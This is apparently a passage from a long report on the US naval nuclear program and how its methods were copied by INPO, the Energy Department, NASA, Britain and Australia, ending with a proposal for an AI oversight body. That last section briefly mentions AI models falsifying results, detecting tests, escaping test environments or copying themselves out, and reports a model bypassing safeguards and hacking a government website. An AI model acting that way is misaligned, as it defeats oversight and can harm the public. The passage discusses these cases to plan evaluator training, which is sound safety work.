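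Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender applied similar ideas to nuclear submarines in *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995). A submarine needs both strict central rules and a crew that can act alone, which seem incompatible. Bierly and Spender argued that a shared culture makes them compatible. People who have gone through the same selection and training will usually do what headquarters would want, even when they can't ask.

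Charles Perrow had already made the pessimistic case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however good the staff. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways nobody predicted. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows so quickly from the last that people have no time to intervene. Safety devices can even make things worse, because they add more parts that can interact.

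Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had a nearly spotless public record, but he found many close calls in the archives, including several during the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that military discipline and secrecy encouraged people to hide mistakes and made it harder for the organization to learn from them.

The Program's record is consistent with Perrow's theory. If the Program's reactors are as simple and stable as it claims, they are less complex and less tightly coupled than a large power station, and their design may deserve some of the credit that people usually give to the culture. Perrow also predicted accidents would be rare, and 7,600 reactor-years may not be long enough to see one.

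Sagan's objection is harder to answer. The sailors who shared exam answers at Charleston had a strong common culture, which helped them keep the secret for seven years. *Hampton*'s crew had the same schools, rules and inspections as other submarine crews, but still faked records of water tests. The optimists mostly chose to study organizations already known for success, which makes it easy to mistake ordinary features of military life for causes of reliability.

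The Soviet comparison supports the optimists on one point, which is that organization and design clearly matter a great deal, even if they can't reduce the risk to zero. The two navies ran broadly similar technology under similar pressure, and the Soviet navy had many more accidents. Archives of near misses like the ones Sagan used would help settle how large the remaining risk is, but the Program's are classified.

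### Why the Program lasted

Survival and safety are separate achievements. The Soviet fleet survived despite being unsafe, and the Army's program closed even though its safety had improved after 1961. The ranking below is for survival and is a judgment based on very few cases.

| Rank | Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A military customer | The Army had no comparable need and closed its program; the Soviet fleet survived its accidents | Says nothing about safety |
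| 2 | Steady orders | Designers, suppliers and schools keep working | Orders depend on the customer |
| 3 | Technical authority | The director can protect training from budget cuts | Depends on who becomes director |
| 4 | Friends in Congress | Saved Rickover in 1953 and put his system into law | Support for the budget varies |
| 5 | The schools | Replace operators who leave | The Army also had a good school |
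| 6 | Directors' long terms | Give engineers stable leadership | Richardson's short term did no visible harm |
| 7 | A standard reactor type | Lets experience carry over between ships | Soviet pressurized-water reactors had accidents |

The most important reason the program lasted is that its customer, the Navy, needs it. No other engine lets a submarine stay underwater for months, so every admiral who wants submarines has to support the organization that makes their reactors work. Army commanders had less reason to support the Army's reactor program because they could buy diesel generators instead.

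Because of that need, the Navy places steady orders, which keep its reactor maker in practice. Defense Daily's *BWXT Wins $1.4 billion In Naval Nuclear Propulsion Contracts* reports awards that include about $1.3 billion for fiscal 2026 materials that take a long time to produce, the first of five yearly orders. BWXT is the Navy's only reactor supplier, and each reactor takes six to eight years to make, according to The War Zone's *Legislators Demand Navy Prove Trump Class Battleships Won’t Sink U.S. Nuclear Shipbuilding*. If orders stopped for a few years, the Navy might have to rebuild the skill of making reactors from scratch.

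Technical authority ranks above the schools because it helps keep them open. The surface fleet also had a classroom course, until the Navy cut it to save money. A budget officer who wanted to replace Nuclear Power School with training discs would have to persuade or overrule a director who has an eight-year term and legal responsibility for training. Judged on safety alone, authority should probably come first in the table, with the schools and the reactor design close behind.

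Congress's role is hard to classify. Its support was decisive in 1953 and has been strong since, but not unlimited. The Energy Department side of the budget grew from $775 million in fiscal 2008 to $2.134 billion in 2026, not adjusted for inflation. But the Department of Energy (2025) had requested $2.346 billion for 2026, about 10% more than it got. Senators can also cause trouble for the program without meaning to. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* reports that Houston waited about six months for confirmation while one senator blocked all military promotions over an unrelated policy. His predecessor stayed on in the meantime.

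The Program's reactors are standard only in their basic type, which has been the same since *Seawolf*. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, reports that the Program had operated 562 cores of 33 different designs by its 75th year. That is about 17 cores per design. The Program's engineers have therefore had regular practice at changing a familiar machine, which may maintain their skills better than repeatedly building the same one would.

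### Safe reactors on idle submarines

A safe reactor doesn't guarantee that a submarine can go to sea. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026) reported in August that the US Navy lost more than 15,000 operating days over ten years to maintenance delays and idle time on its active attack submarines. That is equivalent to having four of its roughly 50 attack submarines out of action for the whole decade. The Navy spent an estimated $3.4 billion maintaining the affected submarines and paying their crews during those days.

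The Navy's own shipyards finished only 11% of major maintenance jobs on attack submarines on schedule from fiscal 2016 to 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy attack submarine maintenance has been done on time just 11%* (2026). Some submarines also wait at the pier before the work begins because their certification for normal operations has run out and no shipyard can take them (Peck, *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*, 2026).

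GAO had earlier counted 10,363 days lost between 2008 and 2018 (The Washington Times, 2018). The two periods overlap and the auditors may have counted differently, but the problem doesn't seem to have eased over the longer run. The admiral in charge of submarine programs says the Navy is now recovering lost days (Fabey, *US Navy notes improvements in submarine force maintenance and operational availability*). According to Breaking Defense (2026), GAO agreed that delays on operational submarines had fallen but expected longer waits for those due to retire.

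GAO calculated that 15 attack submarines could sit idle for more than 14,000 days in all while awaiting decommissioning between fiscal 2026 and 2030. Defense One (2026) describes one that will wait 1,414 days with a full crew, at a cost of about $300 million. It can't dive because its certification has expired, so the Navy is using it to train crews in port.

An officer could serve a full three-year tour on that submarine without ever taking it to sea. The Program would count the officer as qualified and the reactor as safe, and its retention figures would look fine. But the officer would be three years closer to a senior post and would have gained little of the experience it requires.

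Not all of this is Naval Reactors' fault. GAO attributes the decommissioning backlog to a lack of shipyard capacity, and the Navy decides how many shipyards to pay for and when each ship goes in. Naval Reactors does set the rules for nuclear work in those shipyards, and following them must add some time, but GAO's headline figures don't separate nuclear work from the rest. Houston told the senators that many of the Program's own key structures date from the late 1940s and need replacing. The Program has been better at protecting its people and standards than at getting the Navy and Congress to replace aging docks and laboratories.

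## Copying the model into other organizations

The Program's success alone doesn't show which of its methods would work elsewhere, but other organizations have borrowed some of them, and each attempt is a rough test of the methods borrowed. American power companies adopted the Program's standards and inspections. The Energy Department tried to build a similar technical staff, and NASA tried to give its engineers similar authority. Britain started its nuclear submarine program with an American reactor, and Australia is sending its sailors to American schools.

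### Civilian power after Three Mile Island

Alarmed by the meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, all the companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta later that year to inspect one another's plants. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of *Nautilus*, and he hired many other Navy veterans. Zack Pate, another nuclear submariner, succeeded him in 1984 and stayed until 1998.

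The best account of INPO's early years is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by Joseph Rees, a political scientist who relied heavily on interviews inside the industry. The title describes the companies' position after Three Mile Island, when a second meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. In a hypothetical case where an accident cost the plant's owner $5 billion and 49 other companies $500 million each, the others would lose $24.5 billion in total, so they would have good reason to pay for inspections of a badly run plant they didn't own.

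Rees says many companies had treated a reactor as one more way to boil water, and had run it like a coal plant until something broke. The Navy veterans brought stricter ideas about procedures, training and personal responsibility. INPO's inspections work roughly like this:

1. About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends two weeks at a plant. Some are INPO staff and others are experienced people on loan from other companies.
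2. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards.
3. They present their findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, who has to respond with a plan.
4. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

The borrowed inspectors do similar jobs at their own plants, so they are hard to fool, and they take good ideas back with them. INPO also accredits each plant's training courses.

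INPO can't fine a company or shut down a reactor, so Pate showed the grades to the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where each could see whose plants had come last. Rees thought this embarrassment was among INPO's most powerful tools. The industry's mutual insurer added a financial reason to improve by requiring INPO membership and considering the grades when it set premiums.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure was not enough. INPO criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's opinion carried weight by then. Pate sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its senior managers after the shutdown, and within months the chief executive and the president had both left.

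### Did INPO make the plants better?

Nuclear plants performed much better after INPO started work. Federal energy statistics show that American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Crawford (1996), in *An Assessment Concerning Safety at Defense Nuclear Facilities*, credits INPO with raising technical competence at the power companies, though he had worked for Rickover and wasn't a neutral judge.

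There are several other possible explanations:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island.
- Operators gained experience, since many of the plants were new in 1980.
- Some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average.
- Electricity deregulation gave owners more to gain from keeping a reactor running.

Economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation, and the mergers that came with it, raised reactors' output by about 10%. But most sales to new owners came after 1999, when output had already risen about 30 percentage points. So deregulation can't explain most of the improvement unless owners prepared for it years in advance. INPO's effect is much harder to separate from the regulator's, because both began pressing the same plants to improve at the same time.

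INPO also didn't prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, 2004) describes how leaking acid ate through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining to hold in the cooling water. Until workers found the hole in February 2002, the regulator had considered Davis-Besse the best performer in its region. The company's self-assessments and government inspections hadn't identified the danger, and evidently neither had INPO's regular visits.

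The oil industry later copied INPO. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety there anyway in 2011. Oil companies also have less reason to inspect each other strictly, because one company's spill doesn't threaten the others' existence the way another meltdown could have threatened all nuclear companies.

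### Admiral Watkins at the Energy Department

James Watkins, a retired admiral whom Rickover had trained, tried to change the Energy Department after becoming its secretary in March 1989. The department's contractors made nuclear weapons at plants with serious safety and pollution problems, and that June the FBI raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado. Watkins sent groups of inspectors called tiger teams to sites across the country.

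The tiger teams found many problems, but Matthews, a member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, describes the oversight of those years as frequent and disorganized. Contractors struggled to keep up with changing requirements, and their output fell sharply. He says risk fell partly because the plants were doing so little. The end of the Cold War had also reduced demand for weapons, so we can't attribute all of the lost output to the inspections.

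Watkins left in January 1993, after less than four years. He had brought in tough inspections, but the department still lacked the engineers to decide what contractors should do about the findings. Its habit of leaving technical matters to contractors went back to the Atomic Energy Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, who believed in a small headquarters.

### What the safety board found in 1996

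Crawford, also a member of the safety board, found that the department was still short of technical expertise. In radiation protection, for example, it had 44 people overseeing more than 3,400 contractor staff at ten main sites, or one for every 77. Only four of the 44 had professional certification, while contractors averaged about ten certified specialists at each major site. In a sample of the department's radiation staff, a third had no technical degree.

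The department had a good opportunity to improve in 1994, when it hired 950 people for organizations responsible for defense nuclear work. The safety board's staff compared the qualifications of 445 of them with the requirements of their jobs, and found that the department had picked highly qualified candidates no more often than it would have by chance. The department filled most of the senior posts by promoting or transferring its own people. Another 470 people hired in 1995 were no better qualified.

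In 1993, the board recommended that the department compare every technical employee's qualifications with what the job required. Three years later, the department was only starting to do this, and it planned to leave the comparisons to supervisors, many of whom had chosen the employees or already judged them well qualified.

Krahn's paper on how Naval Reactors selects and trains its people was an appendix to this assessment, and offered the Program as a model. The department half-owned Naval Reactors, but Crawford found little evidence that it had studied the Program. Both men had worked at the Program's headquarters, Crawford from 1952 to 1963 and Krahn from 1979 to 1983. Their recommendation is therefore weak evidence for the model, but the hiring figures don't depend on it.

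Managers complained that good nuclear engineers were hard to attract. Crawford answered with the example of the department's office at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. After the board criticized the office's staff in September 1994, its managers advertised nationally and received an overwhelming response. Within seven months they had added eight well-qualified people and almost doubled the number of staff with technical degrees.

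The safety board had also built a strong staff from nothing. Its members read applications and interviewed promising candidates themselves, much as Rickover did, and 84% of the technical staff had a master's degree or doctorate. Even so, a 2018 organizational assessment documented internal problems that had badly hurt staff morale and the board's work with the department.

Crawford's other example was Milton Shaw, who had also worked for Rickover. In the 1960s, Shaw built up a capable government staff for the Atomic Energy Commission's civilian reactor program. Crawford calls his leadership outstanding, but many laboratory scientists resented his tight control, and he lost authority over safety research before leaving in 1973. His main project, a reactor that would produce more fuel than it used, never became a commercial success in the United States. Shaw showed that the government could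 hire good engineers, but he did not show that close technical direction suits research on an unproven technology.

### Why the department's reforms took hold weakly

Around 1996, Department of Energy officials responded to the criticism by promising a managers' handbook, a trial of separate career tracks and another joint conference with the board. In April 1997 the board asked for a revised plan, according to the department's list of letters.

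In 2004 Matthews compared the department with a list of 68 desirable qualities, such as technically strong managers and frequent independent inspections. The safety board judged that the department substantially met only 5, partly met 32, and needed to improve on the other 31, which included recruiting and keeping technical staff. The same year, a team at NNSA, the department's weapons agency, reviewed the *Columbia* disaster and found that the agency's problems resembled NASA's (NNSA 2004).

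Matthews wanted the department to create a central safety authority and to keep senior managers with safety duties in their jobs for at least five years. Most senior leaders at headquarters were staying for only about two years. The board's formal recommendation called for the authority but not the minimum terms. The department accepted it and gave the role to its under secretaries, who are political appointees. The board closed the recommendation in May 2014 but still wanted a report within six months on the department's ability to oversee safety, according to a Department of Energy summary.

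The leaders kept changing, which is a more likely reason for these results than a lack of money or candidates, since Y-12 found good people quickly. A leader who stays two years has little reason to start a recruiting program whose benefits will take ten to appear. Naval Reactors also built its staff from nothing, whereas the department had to improve a large existing workforce and found it hard to remove people who weren't qualified.

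The board couldn't force the department to act, because Congress had given it power to investigate and recommend but not to regulate. So the board sometimes did the department's work itself. For example, its members and staff spent a lot of time making sure contractors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina trained reactor operators properly, which left them less time for other sites. Crawford worried that this help would conceal the department's weakness and remove the pressure to fix it.

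### NASA's independent technical authority

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove without them that the shuttle was in danger. The board thought NASA should instead have required proof that the shuttle was safe.

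The board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, the Navy's SUBSAFE program and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. It recommended an independent technical authority that would:

- set technical standards for the shuttle and be the only body able to waive them;
- decide which events counted as abnormal;
- analyze hazards and trends across the whole shuttle;
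- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Waivers mattered because the shuttle program had granted 3,233 of them for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had left more than a third of these waivers unreviewed for ten years.

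This design was closer to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors, where the director is responsible for schedules as well as safety. The investigators adopted Naval Reactors' principle that engineers should control technical requirements, but did not copy its organizational structure.

NASA had already failed at a similar reform. After *Challenger* was lost in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but most safety staff still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. This weakness remained when *Columbia* was lost.

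NASA went further the second time, in 2005, when it made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. He delegated parts of the job to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, who each had the final say on requirements in one area, such as the shuttle's heat shield. As with signature authority at Naval Reactors, the power belonged to a named expert.

The warrant system lasted only about a year. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, gave the authority to the engineering managers at NASA's centers. They already supervised the engineers who worked on the shuttle, so the new system was simpler and put the authority closer to the work. NASA still funded these posts separately from the programs, and the managers could appeal a program manager's decisions up to the administrator. But they also had to stay on good terms with programs that paid for much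 of their centers' other work.

The revised system was soon tested when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against a shuttle launch planned for July 2006. They feared more foam might come loose, though they accepted that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin heard their objections and overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. Their dissent reached the person in charge, unlike the request for pictures of *Columbia*. But the final decision still belonged to an administrator who was also responsible for keeping the program on schedule.

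The shuttle's flight record can't show whether the new authority made it safer. NASA flew 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing another shuttle, but it had lost two in the first 113, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about 67%. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and started inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which could explain any improvement.

NASA's technical authority was an internal policy with no law behind it, unlike the Program's structure, so Griffin could replace it quickly. That flexibility would have been useful if the first design was bad, but a less careful administrator could have used it to weaken the system.

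### Britain's smaller program

Under a 1958 defense agreement with Britain, the United States let Westinghouse sell Rolls-Royce one complete submarine reactor plant, which went into HMS *Dreadnought*. Rickover supported the sale but expected the British to manage alone after that. The transfer succeeded in the sense that the British built their next plant themselves and have had a missile submarine at sea continuously since 1969.

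Keeping enough experienced people has been harder. The defense ministry's nuclear safety regulators repeatedly listed a shortage of suitably qualified staff among the program's main risks in their annual reports, which the ministry stopped publishing in 2017. In early 2024 the Royal Navy advertised on LinkedIn for a rear admiral to be its director of submarines, a post for which a closed career system should have several candidates ready.

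Britain also lost design skill between submarine classes. When work on the *Astute* class fell far behind schedule, the ministry had to bring in engineers from the American shipyard Electric Boat in 2003. A country with about ten submarines can easily go years without designing one, so Britain's experience supports the view that steady orders matter.

A small fleet is also more vulnerable to bad luck. In the earlier example, a navy recruits 106 people a year, and about 31% of them reach ten years' service. A navy a tenth of the size would recruit 11 people and expect three or four to get that far. By chance alone, about one year's intake in ten would produce only one or none. A shortfall that severe would almost never happen in the larger navy.

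Britain ran prototype reactors at Dounreay in northern Scotland until 2015. In 2012, the last one showed signs of a small fault in its fuel, and the Ministry of Defence decided to refuel the submarine *Vanguard* as a precaution. British operators now train in classrooms and on simulators before they qualify aboard, and the US Navy may be moving toward a similar system. Neither navy publishes how long its graduates take to qualify at sea, so we can't tell whether British graduates take longer.

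The British fleet has had no known reactor accident that killed anyone. But it has run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so a clean record would rule out only an accident rate above roughly one per 300 reactor-years. The record doesn't show that Britain can manage safely with too few experienced people.

### Australians in American schools

Australia has never had a nuclear power plant, and all its submariners learned on diesel boats. For now it is using the American schools instead of building its own. According to the U.S. Navy, 12 Australians graduated from Nuclear Power School in October 2024, including the first seven enlisted sailors. The Australian Department of Defence's *Seven Royal Australian Navy enlisted sailors graduate Nuclear Power School* (2024) says the seven had trained alongside American and British submariners since October 2023.

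In April 2025, eight enlisted Australians and five officers finished the next stage of training, on a working reactor (Randall, *First Royal Australian Navy Enlisted Students Graduate Nuclear Power Training*, 2025). Six officers had already completed it (Military Times, *Enlisted Australian sailors trained to use US nuclear attack subs*, 2025). That made 19 fully trained graduates, and more sailors have entered the schools since.

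Australia will need many more. A *Virginia*-class submarine has a crew of about 135. If 50 of them must be nuclear-trained, three submarines will need 150 at sea, plus others to teach, supervise maintenance and replace people who leave. The American schools could easily train that number.

Experience will be a harder problem than training. A sailor who started nuclear training in 2023 will have only nine years' nuclear experience in 2032, when Australia may receive its first *Virginia*-class boat. Australia's first nuclear submarine captains will therefore almost certainly be former diesel submariners, the kind of officer Rickover thought couldn't adapt. Australians are gaining experience aboard American submarines, which should help. If the former diesel officers command their boats well, that will suggest Rickover was too strict, or at least that such officers can adapt with good teachers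 and enough time.

Australia has also chosen not to copy the Program's self-regulation. A 2024 law created a separate naval nuclear safety regulator, although it answers to the defense minister. To hire inspectors, the regulator will have to compete with the navy and the shipyards for the very few people in Australia who understand submarine reactors.

### What traveled and what didn't

| Feature | Civilian power | Energy Department | NASA | Britain | Australia |
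|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful selection | Left to each company | At a few offices | Not part of the reform | Yes, from a small pool | Yes, so far for small groups |
| Demanding training | Yes, with outside accreditation | Uneven | Not part of the reform | Yes, but no prototype since 2015 | Borrowed from the US |
| Strong technical authority | No, INPO only advises | Weak | Yes, but redesigned within about a year | Divided among several bodies | Still forming |
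| Long-serving leaders | Yes, at INPO | No | No | No | Too early to tell |
| Inspections with consequences | Yes | Mostly recommendations | Partly | Yes, by a separate regulator | New regulator |
| Result | Large improvement with several causes | Weak and uneven reform | No more shuttles lost, in only 22 flights | Continuous patrols, staff shortages | Too early to tell |

Training and inspection have been the easiest parts to copy. INPO brought both to dozens of companies without owning a reactor, and Australia can use American courses before it has a submarine. Technical authority was harder to copy because it takes power from existing managers. None of the organizations in this section copied the director's eight-year term, although Pate stayed at INPO for 14 years without a law protecting his job.

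INPO had two advantages over the Energy Department's reformers. Its members expected to suffer if any one of them had an accident, and a regulator could shut down a plant that ignored INPO's advice. The department's contractors faced neither threat to the same degree. INPO could also hire hundreds of people whom the Navy had already trained, so its success depended partly on the Program's earlier work. An organization in a field without such veterans would have to start more slowly, as Rickover did at Oak Ridge.

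Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and they aren't independent, because the same Navy alumni appear in several of them. The organizations also chose to copy the Program, often just after a disaster, when performance usually improves whatever the remedy because people are frightened and money is available. The Energy Department is a useful exception because its reforms stayed weak even though it had faced years of criticism, had a secretary from the nuclear Navy, and had a working example of the Program inside the department.

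## Designing a long-lived AI oversight body on this model

A new AI oversight body could build on existing institutions, whereas Rickover's group at Oak Ridge started from nothing. By late 2026 Britain and the United States had government institutes that tested advanced AI models, and the European Union had an office with legal powers over developers. Two leading companies had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. But private companies own the most capable models, and most of this checking depends on their consent.

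### What exists in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and has over 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is a research organization inside a ministry, with no power to regulate. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts its budget at about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

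The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so it can lose access. In September it said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. In October the minister said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

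The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. One director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The center has stopped publishing its test results, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

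The European Union's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so nobody knows yet how the office will use them.

Most other arrangements are promises by companies. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. The same month, several companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident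 reports* (2026) describes it as voluntary and says that a ten-person oversight committee is under consideration. Illinois is due to start requiring audits in 2028.

Pay is a weak point even at the best-funded institute. A 2025 advert for the British institute, reposted on the job site Jobijoba, offered at most £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a "technical talent allowance". Leading AI companies commonly advertise research jobs at well above £145,000, plus company shares. Like the Navy's nuclear bonuses, the allowance lets the government pay scarce experts more without raising everyone's salary, but a later government could presumably cut it more easily than a salary. Planners most need to know how many evaluators leave each year, but neither institute seems to publish this.

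### Who has proposed copying the Program

The most direct proposal to copy the naval program was for building AI weapons. In *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, published in War on the Rocks, naval flight officer Connor McLemore and nuclear submarine officer Eric Jimenez complained that no single officer was responsible for getting AI into the fleet. They wanted a technically trained leader who answered to the Chief of Naval Operations and also had authority through the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as Rickover had through the Atomic Energy Commission. Sailors would learn basic AI theory at a school, and trained operators would get special pay and faster promotion.

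McLemore and Jimenez admired Rickover mainly for getting a submarine to sea in under eight years. The organization they proposed would buy and run its own systems, so it could dictate terms to contractors as an outside inspector can't. Two of their ideas would still suit an oversight body. They wanted operators to know enough theory to avoid trusting an algorithm blindly, and they thought the people overseeing AI weapons shouldn't work for the companies that build them.

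*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The chapter doesn't discuss the naval program, and the works are mostly about treaties, weapons and civilian regulators. Several call for an AI regulator with deep technical expertise, but that recommendation leaves open how the regulator would keep the experts it hires.

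Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology is useful, partly because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz accepts the differences that critics point to, which are that AI is software, that it spreads and changes quickly, and that companies control it. A planner can reasonably use the Program in the same way, by asking what conditions each of its features depended on and whether an AI oversight body would have the same conditions.

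Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, identifies the hardest thing to reproduce. An AI safety researcher who once worked at an engineering firm, he describes what his colleagues did to make equipment work the first time:

1. They knew exactly what the device should do, and in what conditions.
2. They had a detailed model of how it worked, from the tolerances of each part up to the performance of the whole.
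3. They ran tests that produced a lot of data, and compared the data with the model to find anything it had missed.

Byrnes thinks nobody can do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. If an AGI founded and ran a company, its most valuable work would be things nobody had thought of when writing the specification. But he also calls these methods the bare minimum, because the first AGI with a chance to seize power permanently has to behave well without a rehearsal.

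Some readers thought Byrnes was asking for too much. One suggested specifying only the outcomes to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Another wanted engineers to make AI very reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes replied that a car tested on a warm, dry, indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. They disagreed about how far anyone can extrapolate from safe tests to dangerous situations, and an oversight body would need to answer that question before it could certify anything.

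*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (Arnold, 2022) reports on about ten hours of reading about high-reliability organizations and reaches no strong conclusion. Arnold noticed that the usual examples get quick feedback. An air traffic controller may learn of a mistake within minutes, while a flaw in AI research may stay hidden for years. He thought that designing new aircraft or researching dangerous germs might be a better comparison, and he suggested studying Rickover's training methods. A commenter predicted that most high-reliability practices wouldn't transfer, arguing that people forced to follow burdensome rules that don't fit their work get used to breaking them. The commenter feared that the rules would become empty rituals.

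### Selecting evaluators

An AI body could improve on Rickover's interviews fairly cheaply. It could give each candidate an AI model in which staff have planted a flaw, such as a tendency to falsify results when a task is too hard. The candidate would have a day to investigate and would then explain the findings to three interviewers, who would ask everyone the same main questions and score the answers separately. This would keep the Program's technical content and independent judgments while using a structured format, which predicts job performance better than an unstructured one. The body could also publish a comparison of the scores with its recruits' performance five years later.

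An AI oversight body would need enough good applicants, and security rules reduce their number. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, according to its careers page. But a standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs a clearance, though those involving the most dangerous models presumably do. A talented researcher who has just moved to London could therefore work for an AI company long before working on the institute's most sensitive tests.

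The final interview with the director is easier to copy. A body hiring 25 to 60 people a year could have its director meet every finalist, which would show staff that hiring matters. Letting rejected candidates apply again would be sensible, since Rickover's system had no known appeal and nobody can be sure what makes a good AI evaluator.

### A school for a changing subject

All new evaluators could take a common course of about six months, whatever their background. They would study how developers train models, statistics, the design of experiments, computer security and past incidents. An oral examiner might begin with a model that has refused to help with a cyberattack in every test, and ask why. The student should be able to offer several explanations:

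- The model is unable to carry out the attack.
- It can, but the developer has trained it to refuse.
- It can, but it detected that this was a test.
- The evaluators asked badly, or gave it poor tools.

The examiner would then ask which experiment could tell these apart. A student who had memorized "the model passed" would be unable to answer the first question.

Evaluators also need to look at how an AI system reached its result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, and an evaluator would notice only by reading every step it took.

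The obstacle is that AI safety theory isn't settled, whereas the Program's instructors can teach heat transfer from the same equations for decades. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the British institute told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A school can teach people to recognize those limits, but not yet how to prove that a model is safe.

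The tests also go out of date quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The previous model, released only months earlier, had scored 2%. Scores have kept rising, and the ARC Prize Foundation has replaced its ARC-AGI puzzles with harder ones as models improved. These tests don't measure danger, but tests for dangerous abilities probably go out of date about as fast. If a test stays useful for a year, an evaluator on a four-year tour will use about four, whereas a naval engineer can spend a whole career on pressurized-water reactors. The body should therefore spend most of its classroom time on statistics, experiments and investigation, which won't go out of date, and have evaluators requalify on current models every year.

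### Practice without owning the models

Students at the Program's schools learn on a government-owned reactor. An AI oversight body would need its own models to practice on, running on its own isolated computers. Some of the models could have planted faults. Evaluators could also rehearse an emergency, for example by tracing what an agent did after it escaped from a test environment.

The body could begin without anyone's permission by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Students could learn on models that far behind, but inspectors who have to judge an unreleased model would need newer ones.

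Access to unreleased models matters because testing a model only after its public release could be too late. A car-safety agency can buy a new car and crash it, but Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a very capable model could cause a catastrophe while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Thieves might steal it, or it might copy itself to outside computers.

Practice is risky too. AFP reports that an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A badly isolated exercise at an oversight body could cause a similar incident, so staff should probably qualify in containing models before they learn to test them.

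### How many evaluators to recruit

The staffing formula from the naval example also works here. If the body needs 60 senior evaluators with at least five years' experience, and each serves a four-year tour, 15 posts become vacant each year. The table assumes that everyone passes the school, nobody leaves partway through a senior tour, and the body fills senior posts only by promoting its own staff.

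| Junior staff who leave each year | Still there after five years | Recruits needed each year | Junior staff at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
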